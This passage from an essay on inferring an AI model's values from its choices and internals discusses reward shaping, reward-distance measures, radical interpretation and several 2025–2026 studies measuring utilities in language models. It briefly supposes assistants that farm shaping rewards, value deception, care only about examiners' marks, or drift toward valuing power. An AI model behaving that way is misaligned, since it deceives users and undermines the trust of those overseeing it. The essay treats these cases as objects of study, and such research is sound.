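| Check, then write | 0 + 10 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

The totals are the same, although checking now seems to be worth something in itself. If the assistant kept the bonus of 6 when it left the state, it could earn endless rewards by repeatedly checking its claims and throwing the results away. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, any change other than rescaling and shaping may make a different policy best.

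The equivalence holds for an agent that plans to the end. A short-sighted assistant that compared only the next rewards would write at once under the original rewards (5 instead of 0) but check first under the shaped ones (6 instead of 5).

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses this result to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Its measure, EPIC, first converts each function to a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and turns it into a distance:

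D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only in shaping, scale or a constant, and 1 for exact opposites. It also limits how much an agent pursuing one reward function can lose, as measured by the other. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the conversion uses rewards for steps outside the training data, where a learned reward function may be badly wrong. *STARC* (2023) proves that a small distance under measures like EPIC doesn't ensure a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst possible results, and proposes a family of distances that does.

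With these distances, a developer could measure the slow slide by comparing each checkpoint's reward function with the original. But we can't simply read a reward function off a language model, and the rewards used in training may differ from what the network came to pursue, as they did in CoinRun. Researchers therefore have to infer a model's values from its choices or its internal workings.

### One flip, two explanations

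Option A is to write "no complaints on record", which has a utility of 10 if readers understand it correctly and 0 if it misleads them. Option B is to write that the company keeps no record of complaints, which is clumsier but safe and has a utility of 5. If p is the probability that readers will understand the phrase in A correctly, the expected utility of A is 10p.

| Assistant | p | Utility of A if understood | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Choice |
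|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 5 | A |
| New belief | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 5 | B |
| New value | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 5 | B |

When the assistant learns how readers understand the phrase, p falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the assistant switches to B, though its value hasn't changed. It would also switch if p stayed at 0.9 and the utility of 10 fell to 2. If we see only the switch, we can't tell whether its belief or its value has changed.

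More choices might help us tell the two assistants apart. If we could set p, the assistant with the new belief would return to A whenever p was above 0.5. The one with the new value would never choose A, since even certain success would be worth only 2. This test assumes that the assistant believes the probabilities we give it and that they affect only its beliefs.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) posed the problem in its most general form. Suppose we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, but nothing about his beliefs, his desires or what his words mean. Lewis asked how the physical facts determine the rest. One of his principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spelled this out as choosing the option with the highest expected utility. By itself, this principle allows both explanations of the assistant's switch.

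A second principle, charity, requires us to attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had with his life history. If the assistant has just read that the phrase misleads people, we should conclude that its belief changed. Charity is less helpful if the assistant also went through a month of training on flattering replies. Lewis accepted that several interpretations may be equally good compromises when none fits perfectly, as with "the confused desires of a compulsive thief". But he refused to believe that two very different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they did, he would conclude only that we had not yet found all the constraints.

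*Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that existing decision theories can't supply what Lewis needed. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis relied on, preferences determine only the product of an outcome's probability and its utility, so a probability of 0.2 with a utility of 10 can't be distinguished from a probability of 0.8 with a utility of 2.5. Leonard Savage's theory separates the two, but it requires preferences about acts that have the same consequence whatever happens, even if a meteorite kills everyone. No real agent comes close to having all these preferences. To get the result about scales and constants, we therefore have to either know the agent's beliefs already or idealize its preferences.

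### When the agent may be irrational

The problem gets worse if we do not assume the agent is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases, and turns any reward function into a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. So even knowing exactly what the assistant would do in every situation would not rule out any set of values.

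A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but three of the simplest ones are absurd:

- The assistant values nothing, and its planner produces the same policy whatever the rewards are.
- The assistant gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, and its planner always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The assistant gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and its planner always takes the lowest immediate reward.

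We can build each of these by adding very little to the policy, whereas a realistic account of an agent's aims and biases takes much longer to write down. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same complexity. If the assistant values honesty and pursues it competently, we can equally say that it values deception and always chooses the worst option by that standard. The results about simplicity are partly informal, because the length of a description depends on the language we write it in. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which we can't get from observing behaviour.

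Researchers make such assumptions whenever they fit preferences to data. For example, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that a model usually favours options with higher utility, with some randomness, and occasionally picks an option without regard to utility. This is a reasonable guess about how models err, but even before any data come in, it excludes the deceiver who always chooses badly.

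### What the internals add

Lewis allowed evidence beyond behaviour, since the physical facts about Karl include what happens inside him. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this makes his approach compatible with studying a network's mechanisms, unlike Davidson's version, which starts from behaviour alone.

Inside a network, beliefs and values can affect different things besides choices. If researchers find the activations that carry p and intervene on them to lower it, the assistant should also answer differently when asked what readers think the phrase means. If they instead change whatever makes a correct understanding worth 10, its choices should change but its factual answers should not. An intervention could also provide evidence that the network is not the competent assistant's strange opposite, which values deception and always chooses badly.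 That assistant would need to identify the most deceptive reply and then reject it, and researchers might find that no part of the network does this.

Internal evidence can leave open what a network values. Suppose an activation is high for false sentences and makes the assistant less likely to produce them. We could describe the same wiring as an aversion to falsehood or as an attraction to falsehood that the assistant always resists. The definition of a value excludes the second description, because a value steers choices towards the outcomes it ranks highly. This definition is an assumption about what values are, but functionalists have independent reasons to accept it.

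A network might also have no separate belief and value. Training could produce activations that carry only the product 10p, as might happen with a habit of using a phrase. If that number fell from 9 to 2, there might be no fact about whether the belief or the value had changed.

### Preferences measured in language models

The most ambitious attempt to measure a language model's utilities is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and averaged the answers. They then gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these to the choices:

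probability of choosing x over y = N((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

N(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 2 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triplets formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after long software logs. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems have emerged in these models.

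They also deliberately changed a model's utilities by fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new pairs rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. By the utility criterion, this was a change of values. But the training used the same kind of question as the test, so the model may have learned mainly how to answer such questions.

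Other researchers dispute that one utility function is enough. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and people whom a runaway car might kill. If a model chooses from a single ranking with equal noise for every item, and it picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

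Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows each outcome its own variance, and unequal noise can also break the rule, so the test doesn't refute the formula in general. But the formula can't produce a stable cycle like the one about the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model that chooses this way switches between several consistent rankings, and a mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had one ranking and DeepSeek-R1 14B as if it had nearly five.

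If a model has several rankings, an update could leave each of them intact and change only how often the model uses each one. A single fitted utility function would then misdescribe the change. Inconsistent choices about jokes or moral dilemmas could also come partly from unstable beliefs about the jokes or the people. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to switch rankings even when ordering cities by population, placing Denver third in some rankings and forty-first in another.

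The problem also affects models' judgements about other people's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models what a person would pay for various items, and how much money would make the person indifferent to exchanging one item for another. No single utility function could accurately summarize the answers.

### Whether the rankings guide anything else

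A ranking is a value only if it steers choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices left out of the fitting. They then gave the models tasks such as essays and translations, framed as a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

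Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because when the prompt stressed the need to perform well, their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with work from the normal prompt. Consequences did sometimes affect the work, since work that would benefit a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work for no stated cause.

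The result shows that a coherent ranking in one kind of question may not influence another kind of task. It doesn't quite show that the models lack the corresponding values, because they may have doubted that a sponsor would fund anything, or they may have a policy of working equally hard for every acceptable cause, as an honest translator would. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to measure what the models believed about the sponsor.

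Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did measure beliefs separately. They gave four models medical cases and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They inferred from both answers how large a penalty each model placed on a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The inferred penalties matched between 61 and 82 per cent of the decisions, while the penalties the models reported matched only 24 to 60 per cent.

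The researchers then added the correct probability to the prompt. If this changed only the models' beliefs, they could predict how much each model's decisions would improve by replacing its old probabilities and keeping its inferred costs. The predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvement. When they also let the costs change, the correlation was 0.75. Part of this gain is unsurprising because they estimated the new costs from the same decisions they were explaining. But the models behaved as if deferring had become more costly once the prompt contained a number.

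This is a serious difficulty for the plan to set the probability p ourselves and watch the assistant's choices. If stating a probability also changes how the assistant weighs outcomes, we can compare its utilities before and after an update only if we state the probabilities the same way both times. Even then, we learn about its values only in that kind of prompt.

### A value absorbed into a broader one

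The relations between values can also change. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent may come to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarians, for instance, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about welfare. Ngo suggests that an AI that values curiosity and access to tools might come to value power over the world instead.

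Whether the old value survives depends on how the new one includes it. Suppose the assistant's honesty becomes part of a broader refusal to manipulate people. If the assistant still ranks honest replies above dishonest ones whatever it believes about their consequences, its honesty has kept its role and the assistant has gained further concerns. But suppose the assistant now cares only about benefiting users and is honest because this usually helps them. An honest reply used to have a utility of 6 in itself. Now it has none in itself, only some chance of leading to a benefit with a utility of 10. The alternative is a flattering falsehood with a utility of 5.

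| Chance that honesty benefits the user | Honesty valued for itself | Honesty valued as a means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 1 |

Both assistants choose honesty by the same margin when the chance is 0.6, but only the one that values honesty for itself still chooses it when the chance is 0.1. We would miss this change if we held their present beliefs fixed, so we have to compare the two assistants under many different beliefs, including some that neither has ever had.

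Ngo notes that an AI's behaviour might stay the same when an aligned goal turns from an end into a means. The distance between the old and new weights would also be a poor measure of this change, because the agent could keep most of its goals while the relations between them changed greatly. Ngo calls the reverse process value concretization. For example, an AI that values resources in general might come to value only money after fine-tuning in an environment where money is the only resource. Its choices would reveal this change only when it could gain some other resource.

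Some evidence suggests that researchers can detect means and ends in language models. Mazeika and colleagues gave models 20 short scenarios in which starting situations led to final outcomes with stated probabilities. In larger models, the utility of a starting situation more closely matched the utilities of the outcomes it was likely to lead to. When the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made a promotion less likely, the match was much worse. The models' utilities seemed to follow their ordinary beliefs about what leads to what rather than the stated probabilities.

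### The same choices from different inner roles

Sometimes two systems can't be told apart by changing their beliefs. Wiewiora proves this for a pair of learning programs in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Each program stores a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the total reward to come. One program receives shaping rewards based on a potential, while the other receives none but starts with the same potential built into its Q-values. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

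The two programs' states have different full causal profiles, because only one program receives a bonus when it checks its claims. But this difference doesn't affect what the programs do or learn to do, so it seems right to ignore it when we compare their values. By contrast, an assistant that cares only about examiners' marks would act differently from an honest one if their beliefs about who is checking changed.

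A harder case is a program that looks up the honest assistant's choices in an enormous table with one entry for every situation. It makes the same choices under all the beliefs we might induce, but by the definition of a value it doesn't value honesty, because it has no state that ranks outcomes and combines with beliefs to produce those choices. Further training could expose the difference, because changing the assistant's honesty would affect its choices in many situations, while changing a table entry would affect only one.
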